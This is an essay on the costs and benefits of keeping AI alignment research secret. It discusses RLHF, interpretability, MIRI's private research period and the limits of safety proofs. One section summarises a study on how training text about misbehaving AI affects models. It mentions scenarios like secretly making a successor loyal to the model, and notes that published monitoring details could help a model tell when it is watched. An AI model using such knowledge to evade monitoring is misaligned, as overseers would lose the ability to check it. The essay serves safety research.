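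Christiano and the critic were closer than they had sounded once they compared numbers. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so an extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. These figures are for the release as a whole, and the two disagreed about how much of it to credit to RLHF.

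The evidence on that question was weak. OpenAI had trained one model on answers people had rated highly and a later one with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, although OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. The critic pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, then companies might need RLHF to make a product they can sell. But an outsider had only guessed at how Microsoft trained Sydney, and other commenters blamed poor training data or the chatbot's access to web searches.

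Another commenter argued that either somebody else would have developed RLHF, so Christiano's work made no difference, or nobody would have, so it did harm. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner or differently, and that one still has to weigh any harm against the benefits. He is right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm, so researchers who claim credit for bringing safety forward by a year can't dismiss an equal effect on capabilities by saying those advances would have happened anyway.

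This case is less relevant to publishing than it first appears, because OpenAI both developed RLHF for language models and sold the resulting product. Keeping the method secret might have delayed its competitors, but OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT. The dispute is mainly about what safety teams should research, and whether they should do it inside a company that will sell the results.

### Interpretability

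The second disputed case is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a neural network performs. Alignment researchers want to use it to find out, for example, whether a model is deceiving them. But it could also help engineers make models more capable, since people who understand a machine better can usually improve it.

In 2023, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* described how interpretability research might speed up dangerous AI. Interpretability researchers might find a better network design by accident, or give capabilities researchers an idea for one. Their tools might also let developers test changes faster. The article reported no known attempt to make a network easier to interpret that had also made it more capable. It did identify two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed taking inspiration from Anthropic's work on "induction heads",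 parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it.

The list is short, but the article warned against taking much comfort from it. Interpretability might have done little for capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to be useful for much. The effects are also likely to vary greatly between results, so someone who has published five minor ones without causing harm has learned almost nothing about what a major one would do.

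More recent evidence suggests that understanding a network can help people improve it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier words, with "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of that study was informal and unlike typical interpretability research, but the paper counts these improvements in the field's favour and urges researchers to look for ways to use analysis to build better models. Researchers who follow this advice are deliberately doing what the 2023 article raised as a concern.

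The 2023 article also collected opinions from people in the field, who disagreed. One contributor thought that publishing almost all of this work was straightforwardly good. Another wanted researchers to start using non-disclosure agreements before they made a breakthrough, since setting them up later could waste time. Stephen Casper noted that many techniques for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish those techniques. He added that if a project is too risky to publish, it may be better not to do it at all.

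Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish. He wanted a large field that included academics, some of whom would inevitably be excited about capabilities, and he accepted that it would do some harm. But he would be sad if the field came to reward people mainly for making models better. A commenter on the article was more dismissive, saying that people should hold back any research they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, and that this isn't specific to interpretability.

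### Newcomers who worry too much

Nanda also thinks arguments like Leake's do the most damage to newcomers. *The Security Mindset*, a post by one such newcomer, urged researchers to think about the worst malicious use of their ideas and to be careful about whom they told. It also warned that a partly successful alignment method could prevent extinction but leave people or other minds in a future full of suffering.

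Nanda replied that people new to the field "wildly overthink the harms of publishing", which makes them anxious and more likely to give up. A beginner's idea is probably wrong, and people improve by being wrong repeatedly. Another commenter agreed, despite being quite worried that the alignment field had already accelerated AI. The commenter was concerned about experienced researchers who had made real progress on how to build AGI, and about people trying to speed it up.

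The author at first disagreed, arguing that it was fine to publish something in the mistaken belief that it was great research, but that wrongly believing it was harmless could have irreversible consequences. Nanda answered that almost every internet comment has irreversible consequences, so what matters is how large they are. He also doubted that beginners could simply ask an expert to check each post, and said he would have published less himself if he had felt obliged to show everything to someone senior.

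The author later added a note withdrawing much of the post's support for secrecy. In it, they agreed with Nanda and said they had been too new to judge which research was dangerous. Trying never to advance capabilities, even slightly or indirectly, had also slowed their progress. The author still thought people shouldn't publish research that blatantly advances capabilities.

One person's change of mind points to a practical difficulty with asking everyone to judge their own work, because beginners are the least able to do this and the least likely to have anything dangerous to withhold. It isn't strong evidence about the whole field, and it doesn't address the worry about suffering, which is about what happens if a method works.

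### When AI systems read the research

Publishing alignment theory could affect language models as well as capabilities researchers. Developers train these models on text from the internet, including text about how AI might deceive people and seize power. Models might learn from this text that people expect an AI to deceive and seek power.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and read about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used four versions of the training data:

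- an ordinary collection of web text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI;
- the same collection with nearly all discussion of AI removed;
- the ordinary collection plus artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly;
- the ordinary collection plus artificial documents about AI systems facing similar choices and behaving well.

The artificial documents made up about 1% of the data. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and had written artificial documents to match them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they are a better test of whether the models had learned anything general.

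| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to the unfamiliar questions, while bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. After further training of the kind developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model that had read the extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already seen a lot of it. But when they added the bad examples late in the initial training, they found lasting increases in misaligned choices.

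For someone deciding whether to publish, the most relevant comparison is between the ordinary and filtered data, because it involves text that people actually wrote. Filtering cut misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, but it removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains like HAL 9000, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from removing alignment research. The researchers also couldn't afford to train each model several times to see how much the results varied by chance. The models only picked one of two actions in a short quiz, which is quite different from carrying out a plan.

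The experiment seems to give developers more reason to act than it gives authors. A developer can apparently do more by adding good examples to the training data than by removing every discussion of AI from it, and certainly more than a theorist can by leaving one essay unpublished.

Models may also learn facts from the research that help them evade control. Tice and colleagues mention detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model infer when someone is watching. If researchers publish all their tests for deception, companies may train models until they pass, leaving no unseen tests. The case for withholding such material is stronger, although developers could instead keep it public and filter it out of the training data. No filter is perfect, but a system capable of exploiting these descriptions might eventually work out much of their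 content anyway.

### Sharing with some people

Most people who want secrecy don't want researchers to work in complete isolation. Conjecture's 2022 policy, for example, lets staff share sensitive work with selected colleagues, and it sets rules so they don't have to decide from scratch in every conversation how much they can say. *The Security Mindset* called for something similar for risky alignment ideas in general.

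A company can keep research secret more easily than a field of independent researchers can, because it knows who its employees are and can dismiss anyone who leaks. One commenter on Leake's post proposed a website that would record who had read each sensitive document and alert the administrators when somebody read too many, but another pointed out that readers could take screenshots.

The 2023 article on interpretability recommended widening the audience gradually. An author would start with a private document for a few trusted people and might then post it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Posting on arXiv would reach more academics, and presenting at a major conference would reach still more. Work with little potential for misuse could go straight to a wide audience. This seems sensible, since most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small number of readers who work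 on similar problems. But a popular post can spread beyond its intended audience, and the author can't take it back.

Other people have proposed a network across several organisations whose members would promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. Members could then criticise each other's work without making it public. The hard part is deciding whom to trust, because people who are worried about AI can still be careless, and some work for companies that build it.

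Secrecy can also slow down allies more than rivals. A secret idea tends to spread slowly among allies in different organisations, because each person has to work out whom they may tell. If a rival company or government gets hold of it, everyone there who needs it may know within days.

Stopping publication on a topic can reveal that it is important. In 1940, American and British physicists stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed the sudden lack of papers on what had been an active subject, and he cited this in a letter urging Stalin to build an atomic bomb. Alignment theorists attract much less attention than nuclear physicists did, but a well-known group that suddenly stopped publishing on one topic might also draw attention to it.

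Delayed release is a milder option. Researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the company that makes it and publish the details after the company has had time to fix it. This works because the company can repair the flaw, but there is often nobody who could make an alignment result safe to publish in the meantime. A few months may be enough to test whether an idea improves current models. For more abstract theory, Soares thought it could take five or ten years to see where an idea leads, and by then the delay may have done more harm than it prevented.

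### When anyone can decide to publish

Suppose ten researchers independently have the same idea, and publishing it would do harm. Even after careful thought, each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

When any member of a group can act for everyone, the decision tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic about the result, and that person is often wrong. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that people in this position give weight to what the others would decide, even if their own judgment favours going ahead.

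A second opinion would help a lot. If each of the ten had to persuade one colleague, who independently had a 10% chance of making the same mistake, each pair would have a 1% chance of publishing. The overall risk would fall from 65% to about 10%. The actual improvement would be smaller because colleagues share many assumptions, but experienced researchers still have a good reason to show a worrying result to someone before they post it.

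The same arithmetic applies if everyone must agree before an idea is published. If publishing would do good, and each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will block it. A majority vote would make either mistake much less likely. But researchers can't hold a vote if they are all keeping the idea secret, because they won't know who else has had it.

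The unilateralist's curse also matters less than it first seems to. It applies mainly to ideas that several people are likely to have, and those are the hardest to keep secret. Even if everyone who has the idea now stays quiet, someone else may think of it next year.

### Who pays for secrecy

A well-connected researcher loses relatively little when a circle of colleagues stops publishing, because they still get the private documents, hear about mistakes and know whom to ask. Most of the harm falls on people outside the circle, who may spend a year on an approach that insiders have already abandoned.

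Not publishing is particularly hard on newcomers. One commenter asked Leake how people were supposed to establish themselves as researchers if they couldn't publish. Funders and employers have little else to judge them by, unless someone already in the field will vouch for them. Academics need publications for their careers, so a private field will also have trouble attracting them. When MIRI made most of its research private, its staff still had salaries and colleagues to discuss the work with, but an independent researcher who takes Leake's advice may have neither.

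Keeping alignment theory private also deprives the field of outside help. A private group can invite the experts it knows about, but it can't invite a mathematician it has never heard of, who might have supplied a missing step or spotted an error.

Secrecy also makes it harder to warn people, because governments and companies are unlikely to give up something valuable when a researcher tells them it is dangerous but won't explain why. Leake, however, suspects that telling the public how powerful AI is does more harm than good, because some people who hear this will decide to build it, and it takes only one sufficiently capable group to kill everyone.

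## What happened when MIRI closed its research?

From about 2017 to 2020, MIRI tried to develop alignment theory in private. This is the best-documented attempt of its kind, but most of the documents come from MIRI itself and describe how staff felt about the research without giving its technical details.

### What MIRI had already published

In 2014 MIRI published a research agenda on what it later called embedded agency. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game, but a real AI would be a small part of the world it reasons about. It would also have to reason about itself, and some of its parts might work against others.

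One problem on the agenda concerned agents that build their own successors. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor with the same rule and axioms. It would have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, implies that the AI can't prove this in general if its axioms are consistent. The AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with still weaker axioms, and so on. MIRI called this the tiling agents problem because it wanted a design that could repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor.

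Logical induction, from 2016, became MIRI's best-known mathematical result. It models a reasoner's beliefs as a market in mathematical statements, where the price of each statement, between $0 and $1, is the reasoner's probability that it is true. A logical inductor sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices repeatedly failed to reflect a simple pattern, some trader could exploit it forever. The algorithm for setting these prices is far too slow to be useful, but it showed such a reasoner is possible in principle. MIRI's researchers also wrote several papers on decision theory, and a leading philosophy journal later accepted one of them.

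MIRI was already cautious about releasing research before it made nondisclosure the default in 2018. Nate Soares quoted a board member, Anna Salamon, who recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory.

### The policy and its reasons

The new research began in 2017 with ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that produces today's neural networks. The alternative had to be as widely applicable but much easier to understand and to aim at a chosen goal. They also wanted to test their ideas by writing software, so MIRI began hiring engineers as well as mathematicians.

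Soares announced the "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in November 2018. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios the attempt was useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

Soares gave five reasons for the policy:

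1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.
2. Its ideas were still half-confused and wouldn't be much use to a wider audience.
3. Researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they didn't have to explain their work or justify their intuitions to outsiders.
4. Insights about alignment might help capabilities research, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
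5. Even when the worry turned out to be silly, it helped to share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers later, before any wider release.

The first three reasons are about speed and focus. The last two begin with a worry about capabilities, but the benefit Soares claimed is again mostly focus. He thought researchers who expected to publish were avoiding any idea that might turn out to be dangerous, often without noticing, and that these ideas could include most of the deep insights they were looking for.

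These reasons call for different amounts of secrecy. People who only need to concentrate can publish everything afterwards, but those who might find something dangerous need to be able to withhold it indefinitely. If they expect to publish everything eventually, they may keep censoring themselves.

### Thinking in closed rooms

Soares's evidence for the fourth reason came from retreats and rooms that MIRI had set up as "closed". Everyone there understood that the ideas would stay private, except perhaps after a long and irritating approval process and with everyone's active support. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. He added that people don't notice how much effort they spend imagining others' reactions until they have worked this way for a while.

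Soares's account is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the closed rooms produced better research. He didn't report how many people had noticed the effect or compare what they produced in open and closed rooms. A retreat also removes interruptions and brings together people who enjoy working with each other, which could help even if they published everything.

MIRI had a similar experience in 2020, when the pandemic led many of its researchers to live and work together in rural areas. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the staff reported that coordination and research felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles. Their biggest change of direction in this period was to move away from the research they had begun in 2017. They may have been thinking better, but if so, the earlier enthusiasm of researchers working in private had not been a reliable sign of progress.

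### Faraday's notebooks

To explain why nobody would miss MIRI's unfinished ideas, Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks. Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena, guided by intuitions that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations. Most practical scientists could reasonably skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, so Faraday didn't need to promote his notebooks. Soares expected alignment theory to become similarly compact one day, though probably less so than Maxwell's equations, and he thought MIRI could wait until then to spread it. He also took the example as evidence that such insights often come from small communities.

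This is a good reason to spend little time on publicity but a poor reason for secrecy, because Maxwell needed to read Faraday's work to do his part. Faraday had published his experiments for decades in the Royal Society's journal. Maxwell was born in 1831, the year Faraday discovered that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current, so Faraday could hardly have put him on a list of trusted readers.

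A private group has to find its Maxwell among the people it already employs or knows. Soares partly addressed this by inviting outsiders who were working on the same confusions to get in touch, and he was willing to share findings with other closed groups. But outsiders had to come forward without knowing what they would be working on.

### What the policy cost

Soares also listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge their ability.
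- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less feedback and fewer ideas from outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take time and effort, and would have social costs.

He planned to work hard on the recruitment problem and wasn't very worried about the loss to other researchers. He expected MIRI to face the other drawbacks in full, but still thought the policy would speed up its research significantly.

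Recruitment seems to have gone fairly well. MIRI (2019) told donors that it had doubled its research team in two years, though it announced the policy only halfway through that period. It could also meet candidates at workshops and summer programmes, so it didn't have to rely on published work to attract them.

The loss to other researchers may have been more serious than Soares thought. He argued that hardly anyone used MIRI's theories, and that even people who had read its papers often misunderstood their purpose. But one commenter, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to spend it rediscovering what MIRI already knew, though they still thought the policy might be beneficial. Another pointed out that the people who would make the main breakthroughs might not be researchers yet, and were learning the subject by reading MIRI's work.

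MIRI aimed to raise $1 million at the end of 2019 and received $601,120 from more than 250 donors, according to its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). In *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, MIRI said several donors had told it that they disagreed with its policy of closed research or couldn't compare it with other charities without seeing more research. MIRI also blamed lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in American tax law, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to secrecy.

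Larger funders more than made up the difference. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, nearly four times its 2017 budget, although some of this paid for moving staff during the pandemic. A large funder can presumably ask for a private explanation of the work, which is less practical for someone giving a few hundred dollars.

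The loss of feedback could have done the most harm, and its effect is the hardest to measure. When Soares announced the research, one commenter doubted that any alternative to neural networks could do what he wanted. The commenter argued that a system that recognises cats has to be complicated, so a different design might still be impossible for a person to understand. Soares had already said that MIRI's algorithms wouldn't be sorting cat pictures anytime soon, but this doesn't answer the objection, since he hoped they would eventually be as widely applicable as gradient descent. The researchers may have had a good answer, but they couldn't give it in public without revealing the technical details, which the commenter needed to improve the objection.

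### How the research turned out

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die out soon, and that some hoped it might eventually lead to progress on every basic alignment problem on their list. He admitted that the evidence for this was mostly abstract argument, with few demonstrations. By December 2019 MIRI thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

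A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling the work back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research or moved to different experiments.

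Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause, but it could have contributed to bad execution or a wrong theory, since outsiders might have suggested a better way to test the theory or noticed a mistake in it. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

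To MIRI's credit, its leaders recognised the failure themselves and announced it. Groups that work in private can easily keep believing in a project for much longer, especially when money is still coming in. But the announcement came nearly four years after MIRI moved much of its effort to this research, and outsiders can't tell whether an open project would have found the problem sooner.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and published long discussions of why it was so pessimistic. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and politicians had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. One member of MIRI disagreed and thought research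 was still what MIRI could do best.

This reversed MIRI's 2018 approach of leaving outreach to others, but MIRI didn't present it as a verdict on secrecy. Donations have since recovered. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI reported raising about $3.4 million in its first fundraiser since 2019, its best result ever, although it had hoped for $6 million. Public interest in AI had grown so much by then that the comparison with 2019 is weak evidence of what donors think of secrecy.

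### Which results came out

In 2018 Soares mentioned he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem while working on the new research. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". The long list of public work that MIRI compiled at the end of 2020 didn't include it, and he doesn't appear to have published it since. Other researchers haven't been able to check the proof or see whether he solved the version they cared about.

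MIRI doesn't appear to have released the technical content of the 2017 research. Outsiders know its general aims, that much of its code was written in Haskell, and that its leaders lost hope in it.

MIRI continued to publish other theory, and in 2020 it named two pieces as its most interesting public work that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner is considering. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so these results don't show what the private work was like.

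One defender of the policy described it less strictly than Soares had. In this account, researchers could publish a project without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public, and the policy was meant to remove the pressure to decide too early. If so, the researchers themselves may have chosen to withhold much of the unpublished work.

### Secrets between colleagues

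The fullest account of secrecy inside MIRI, Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), covers the period before the 2018 announcement. Taylor worked at MIRI as a researcher from 2015 to 2017 and counts logical induction among the best research she has done. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI.

Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive around 2017, as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many researchers had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and others were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because a truthful answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their own work to an executive, who could put them in touch with people doing something similar. She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about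 when AGI might arrive, arguing that open discussion might make it arrive sooner.

A former colleague of Taylor's, who had worked at MIRI for almost exactly the same period, remembered it differently. This person agreed that MIRI had become more secretive, but described fairly basic precautions for ideas that might help someone build AGI. The colleague thought the main worry had been a race between DeepMind and OpenAI, and didn't remember anyone being forbidden to know at least roughly what others were doing. Soares said this account more or less matched his own memory. He thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she recalled but had misunderstood him in some of the conversations she described.

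Taylor also had a severe mental health crisis in late 2017. She had come to believe that she could destroy everything herself, which she thought was hardly surprising after more than a year of being encouraged to think that a blog post could destroy the world. Others in the discussion strongly disputed how much MIRI was to blame, and a forum thread isn't enough evidence to establish what caused an illness. But the former colleague, who disagreed with Taylor about the secrecy, agreed that excessive guilt about AI safety was common to several people's breakdowns. An organisation that asks its staff to treat ordinary conversations as dangerous should probably expect some of them to become very distressed.

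Some readers thought it made no sense to keep secrets from colleagues who already understood the danger. Others replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely do this so that one careless or dishonest person can't reveal everything.

Both sides have a point. By Conjecture's reasoning about leaks, thirty people who are each 99% reliable have a 74% chance of keeping a secret. If they work in six groups of five and share secrets only within a group, the chance of keeping any one secret rises to 95%. But the number of pairs who can talk freely falls from 435 to 60. That is a very large loss for research that depends on unexpected connections between projects. Soares himself was excited in 2018 by connections between strands of research that had at first looked unrelated.

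Taylor's account also seems to conflict with Soares's fifth reason. He wanted researchers to share ideas with each other before deciding whether the ideas were dangerous, but she described having to be careful with colleagues too. Perhaps the 2018 policy was partly meant to fix this. MIRI may also have shared ideas freely within some projects and very little between them. Nobody has published a comparably detailed account of working at MIRI after the announcement.

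### How much one failure can show

Nobody knows how the same research would have gone if MIRI had done it in public. At about the same time as it closed its research, MIRI also moved to a new approach, hired engineers and roughly doubled its research team. Any of these changes could have helped or hurt its work.

The difficulty of the problem makes the failure even less informative. Suppose someone initially thinks secrecy is equally likely to help or harm this kind of research. They give a project like MIRI's a 10% chance of success if secrecy helps and a 2% chance if it harms. If the project fails, their estimate of the chance that secrecy helps should fall only from 50% to 48%, because failure was very likely either way. A success would have raised it to 83%.

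If they had expected an easier problem, with an 80% chance of success if secrecy helps and 40% if it harms, the same failure would have lowered the probability they gave to secrecy helping from 50% to 25%. People who share MIRI's view of how hard alignment is should therefore learn very little about secrecy from MIRI's failure. Those who think the problem is easier have more reason to blame secrecy, though they may also think MIRI chose a bad approach that would have failed even if the research had been open.

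The closest thing to a comparison group for MIRI's private research is the theoretical work it kept publishing. In 2020 MIRI scaled back the private research but not its work on agent foundations, some of which was public. This is only weak evidence for openness, because MIRI had put its greatest hopes in the private research. It judged that research by whether it could lead to a safe AGI in time, a standard that none of the public work had met either.

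Outsiders also can't learn much from the failure while the details are private. Someone who now wants to develop an alternative to gradient descent can't find out what MIRI tried, and might spend years repeating it. MIRI may still have a reason to withhold the details, since some of its staff thought in 2020 that the theory could be rescued, and an idea that hasn't helped alignment might still help capabilities. But Soares's policy always allowed MIRI to decide later what to release and to whom. Even a short account of which ideas failed, shared with a few outside researchers, would let them check MIRI's explanation of what went wrong.

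## Can a lone researcher know that a solution is correct?

If MIRI's private research had produced a proof that some AI design was safe, its staff would still have had to decide whether to believe the proof. Anyone who solved the problem alone would be in the same position. Building the system is a poor test if its first serious failure might kill everyone. A researcher's confidence is also a poor test, since someone who has overlooked a mistake can feel just as sure as someone who hasn't made any.

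### How a solution can be wrong

Suppose a theorist claims to have proved that a certain AI will never deceive its operators. The claim could fail in any of these ways:

- The proof contains a false step. Perhaps the theorist uses a lemma that holds only for systems with finitely many states, and this system has infinitely many.
- The theorist has made a specification error. If the definition of deception covers only statements the AI believes to be false, the AI can satisfy it and still mislead people with carefully chosen truths.
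- The proof rests on a false assumption about the real system. It may assume that the AI can't alter the hardware it runs on, when in fact it can.

Cryptographers divide their proofs in much the same way. *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?* lists a security model (the attacks a scheme should withstand), assumptions about which computations are hard, and a proof that connects the two. It calls the security model the most important part. Before cryptographers adopted this approach in the 1980s, they considered a scheme secure until somebody broke it, by which time people might already be relying on it.

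Outside readers are best at catching false steps. A mathematician who knows the techniques can find one without caring about AI at all.

A reader can catch a specification error without following the proof, but has to think of a case the definition gets wrong. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* gives a good example involving the security of someone's property. A person living in an impregnable fortress could still lose everything if a hostile AI used a convincing but wrong philosophical argument to persuade them to adopt its goals. A definition that mentions only theft and force would miss this case. A philosopher or a lawyer might well notice the omission before the mathematician who wrote the definition does.

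False assumptions about the real system are harder to spot, since the reader has to know how the system works in practice. For example, when a computer using Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol for encrypting internet traffic, couldn't decrypt a message, it sometimes replied with a padding error. These replies seemed harmless, and the formal model of the protocol left them out. As Linux Magazine's *Provable security and other problems in modern cryptography* explains, researchers then showed that an attacker could use them to decrypt the entire message without breaking the encryption scheme. An engineer who had seen the error messages was better placed to notice the problem than a theorist who had only read the model, but there may be no such engineer for an AI that nobody has built yet.

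Given these differences, a group that wants secrecy could compromise by publishing its definitions and the statement of its theorem while withholding the method. Outsiders couldn't check the proof, but they could look for specification errors. Even Tamsin Leake, who wants most AI research kept private, thought work on what to aim an AI at was usually good to publish.

### Would a careful team know when to stop?

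In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser became executive director of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and invited questions from LessWrong readers in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*. The comments include a long exchange between Wei Dai and Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute.

Shulman thought that with plenty of money the institute could assemble a team of fairly competent researchers. Dai asked how talented a team would have to be for its attempt to build a Friendly AI to do more good than harm. The team might create a dangerous AI by accident while experimenting, or build one that it wrongly believed to be friendly. It might also leak its advances or start an arms race. A team too weak to build anything can't do much damage, so extra talent could make things worse before making them better. Dai wasn't convinced that even world-class talent would be enough.

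Shulman worried less about a team's talent than about its members' judgment and motives, its culture, and whether it worked out the theory before writing code. These concerns were the basis of his argument, which Dai later quoted, for a small team that could stop. If such a team held very high standards of proof and couldn't show that a design was safe, it would probably build no AI rather than a dangerous one. He described the ability to stop as something to aim for when choosing the team, not a guarantee.

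Dai replied that he feared a design that the team *could* show to be safe, because the proof or the definition of safety might turn out to be wrong. He said this "happens a lot in cryptography", even after decades of research into how to write such proofs and definitions, and he thought a proof of Friendliness would be much harder to get right. He recommended a review by Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), *Provable Security in the Real World*, which warns that protocols can be vulnerable to attacks that the formal analyses don't cover. Another participant noticed that the review cited an attack Dai himself had found on the SSH2 protocol.

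One commenter objected that proofs about algorithms don't seem to fail as often as proofs about cryptography. Dai suggested two reasons. People can test an algorithm before trying to prove that it works, so they seldom set out to prove something false. Correctness is also easier to define for an algorithm than security is for a cryptosystem. He thought Friendliness was even harder to test and define than security, and Shulman agreed.

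Dai was right that a policy of stopping protects a team only if the team can recognise when it has failed. The policy can even mislead, because a team that keeps discarding designs gets many chances to fool itself, and could still honestly say that it had rejected everything it couldn't prove safe. If a team works through 20 unsafe designs, and each has an independent 5% chance of yielding a faulty proof that convinces everyone, the chance of at least one such proof is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

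Another participant was confident that a team of people like themselves would be very unlikely to build a dangerous AI, because they knew when they understood something and when they didn't. They thought this self-knowledge mattered more than ability, but admitted that it seemed harder to test. Someone who was bad at judging their own understanding might make the same claim just as sincerely. Other people can tell the difference only if the person has made earlier claims that someone else could check.

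### What a proof is still good for

MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) said that a Friendly AI with a proof might work, but one without a proof definitely wouldn't. It did not claim that a proof would make an AI certainly safe, and it said that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often misunderstood them. MIRI expected friendliness to be much harder to specify correctly than security, since it involves a lot of philosophy and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy".

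In the discussion under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted proofs. An AI that improves itself may modify its own code a billion times. If each change has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption is about 63%. He hoped that exact methods could remove the independent risk from each change, since a computer chip is a very predictable environment. This is a sensible use of proof, but it doesn't fix specification errors. If the AI starts with a slightly wrong definition of what people want, it will keep that definition through every change.

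A proof can also reduce the amount that outsiders have to check. *In defense of Provable Security* (2013) agrees with a critic that proofs can't replace people who try to break a scheme, but argues that proofs can narrow down what those people need to attack. If cryptographers can show that an encryption scheme and a signature scheme are both secure as long as one mathematical problem is hard, everyone can concentrate on that problem. An alignment theorist could help critics in the same way by reducing a complicated design to two or three assumptions that they can attack directly.

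Cryptographers have argued bitterly about how much their proofs are worth. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics was often of limited relevance to their field. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich said it felt "ridiculous" to answer such a claim and accused them of basic philosophical mistakes. Experts still couldn't agree on what a proof had established, even after several decades of work on problems far better defined than alignment.

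### A gap that stood in public for six years

In 1994 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP, a way to prepare a message for encryption. It mixes the message with random data, then applies a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a private key can reverse. The best-known such function is RSA. RSA-OAEP became the industry standard for RSA encryption, perhaps partly because so many people believed somebody had proved it secure.

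In the attack they wanted to rule out, an attacker intercepts an encrypted message and can persuade the owner of the key to decrypt any message except that one. In a secure scheme, this shouldn't help the attacker learn anything about the intercepted message.

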